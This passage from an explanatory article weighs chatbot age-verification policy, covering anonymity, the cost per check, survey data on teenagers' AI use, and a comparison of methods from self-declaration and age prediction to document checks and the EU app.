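Compulsory checks would also affect adults who could easily pass. Some people use a chatbot without an account because they don't want anyone to connect them with their questions. For example, they might think they have caught HIV or want to know whether their employer is breaking the law. The company can still see their internet address, but using the chatbot this way feels private enough for them to ask. A request for a passport could put them off, even if the age-checking company deleted the image immediately.

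Informatics Europe, an association of university computing departments, warns that compulsory checks threaten anonymity and could discourage people from using privacy tools. It wants policymakers to focus on the sources of harm rather than on who the users are. For a chatbot, that would mean safer defaults for everyone, which require no age data.

A zero-knowledge proof could preserve most of this anonymity if people trusted it. Someone worried about HIV may not know or believe that the website can't learn their name. Phishing could make this worse. Any website can ask the EU app for a proof, and users who get used to age requests may also send a passport photo in response to a fake request.

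### The price per check

Age-checking companies rarely publish what they charge large customers. The pornography companies that challenged the Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* put the cost at $40,000 or more for 100,000 checks, which is at least 40 cents each. They had an interest in making the checks sound expensive. Stripe, a payments company that also verifies identities, has advertised $1.50 for a check that compares a document with a selfie.

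At those prices, checking a million users once would cost between $400,000 and $1.5 million, while checking only the 133,000 accounts flagged in the earlier example would cost about $53,000 to $200,000. OpenAI could easily afford either, but the lower cost is one reason companies prefer to predict ages first.

A small company may find age checks much harder to afford, because it pays to check everyone who tries the product but earns money from only a few. Suppose 5 in 100 new users of a companion app subscribe at $10 a month. The company receives $50 in the first month and spends between $40 and $150 on checking all 100 users. It also loses the adults who leave when they see the request. It could check only people who subscribe, but the free version would then have to be safe for minors.

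This cost has some benefit. Small companion apps include some of the services most likely to offer sexual roleplay, and a company that can't afford to keep children away from it perhaps shouldn't offer it. The case for sparing small companies is stronger for those that make homework helpers or coding assistants, where checks would raise prices for users but prevent little harm. Age signals and the EU's free, open-source app could reduce the expense for both kinds of company, though each would still have to build them into its product.

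### What teenagers lose when a chatbot refuses them

The most obvious loss for children blocked by stronger checks is help with schoolwork. In its survey of American children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media found that 85% of those who used AI had used it for schoolwork or homework, and 48% did so at least weekly. Among users aged 16 and 17, 94% had used it for schoolwork or homework.

A ban might take more from pupils who were already struggling. Of the children who had trouble staying focused on assignments, 56% used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 45% of the others. But the survey measured use, not learning, and some of these children may be letting the chatbot do the work. Among those who used AI for homework, 16% said they had difficulty starting or finishing it without AI, which could mean that they need the help or that they have come to depend on it.

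Many teenagers also ask AI about matters they might not raise with an adult:

| Use of AI | Share of 9- to 17-year-old AI users |
|---|---|
| Information or advice about their health or body | 57% |
| Advice on decisions about their future or goals | 49% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 40% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |

When the children were asked whom they would turn to first with a question about their health or body, 73% chose an adult and 12% chose a chatbot. Among daily users of AI, 27% chose a chatbot. Some of the children who chose a chatbot could ask an adult if they had to, but others have good reasons not to. For example, a 15-year-old who thinks she is pregnant may be afraid of her parents.

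Among children who used AI, 45% of those who felt lonely often or sometimes had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of the rest. Lonely children would miss a chatbot most and are also most at risk of depending on it. Losing access could push a lonely child towards classmates or leave them with nobody to talk to, and the survey can't show which is more likely.

The figures overstate how much access teenagers would lose under an age limit on chatbots, because the survey's definition of AI included search summaries and school learning tools, which would remain available. The loss also depends on the quality of the answers. A chatbot that explains contraception correctly is valuable to a teenager with nobody to ask, while one that misses hints that a user is suicidal may be worse than having no chatbot. This favours a well-made teen mode over exclusion, provided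 it answers the embarrassing but harmless questions that teenagers are least likely to ask at home.

### What supporters of age checks reply

More than 400 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against age assurance in early 2026. They warned of attacks on centralised systems and, according to Biometric Update, said nobody yet knows what effect the checks will have. The age-check industry's trade association, AVPA (2026), replied that the researchers had judged all age assurance by its worst designs, those that centralise data and depend on identity documents.

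The association is right that the design matters. The IDScan leak exposed names and licence numbers, whereas a leak of proofs showing only that people are over 18 would reveal almost nothing. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) treats that breach as a reason to adopt digital credentials that reveal less. Other supporters quoted by Biometric Update want independent testing, strict limits on data, and the company that checks ages to be separate from the one that receives the result.

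But as of December 2026 the best design is still being piloted, so users face the checks that companies already run. The industry's reply would be more convincing if laws required the least revealing method that works. New York's chatbot law partly does this by requiring a more private option.

The next table compares the methods as the main services and the EU design use them.

| Method | What it collects | Who holds the data, and for how long | What the chatbot company learns | Adults most likely to have trouble |
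|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A typed age or a tick | The chatbot company, normally as long as the account exists | The stated age | Almost none |
| Age prediction (ChatGPT) | Nothing new, but it analyses chats and habits | OpenAI, with no stated deletion date | A likely age group | Those whose use resembles a teenager's |
| Facial age estimation (Claude) | A selfie | Yoti, until it has checked the age | Pass or fail | Young or young-looking adults |
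| Document check (ChatGPT) | Name, birth date, photo and usually a selfie | Persona, for up to seven days | Birth date or age result | Those without a valid document |
| Age signal | The birth date on a phone account, sometimes with proof | Apple or Google, normally as long as the account exists | An age band | Those without a suitable phone or account |
| EU app | A document or digital identity at enrolment | The issuer, which need not keep a permanent record | Over 18 or not | Those without a suitable phone or accepted ID |

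A company can use different checks for different users. It could accept an age signal or an "over 18" proof from users who have one, offer the rest a face check, and ask for a document only if that fails. It could also wait to check age until someone wants a feature that is unsafe for minors, so a 50-year-old who uses the chatbot for spreadsheets would never have to prove their age. The adults who show a document would then mostly be those who want restricted material and have no easier way to prove their age, a much smaller group than all chatbot users.
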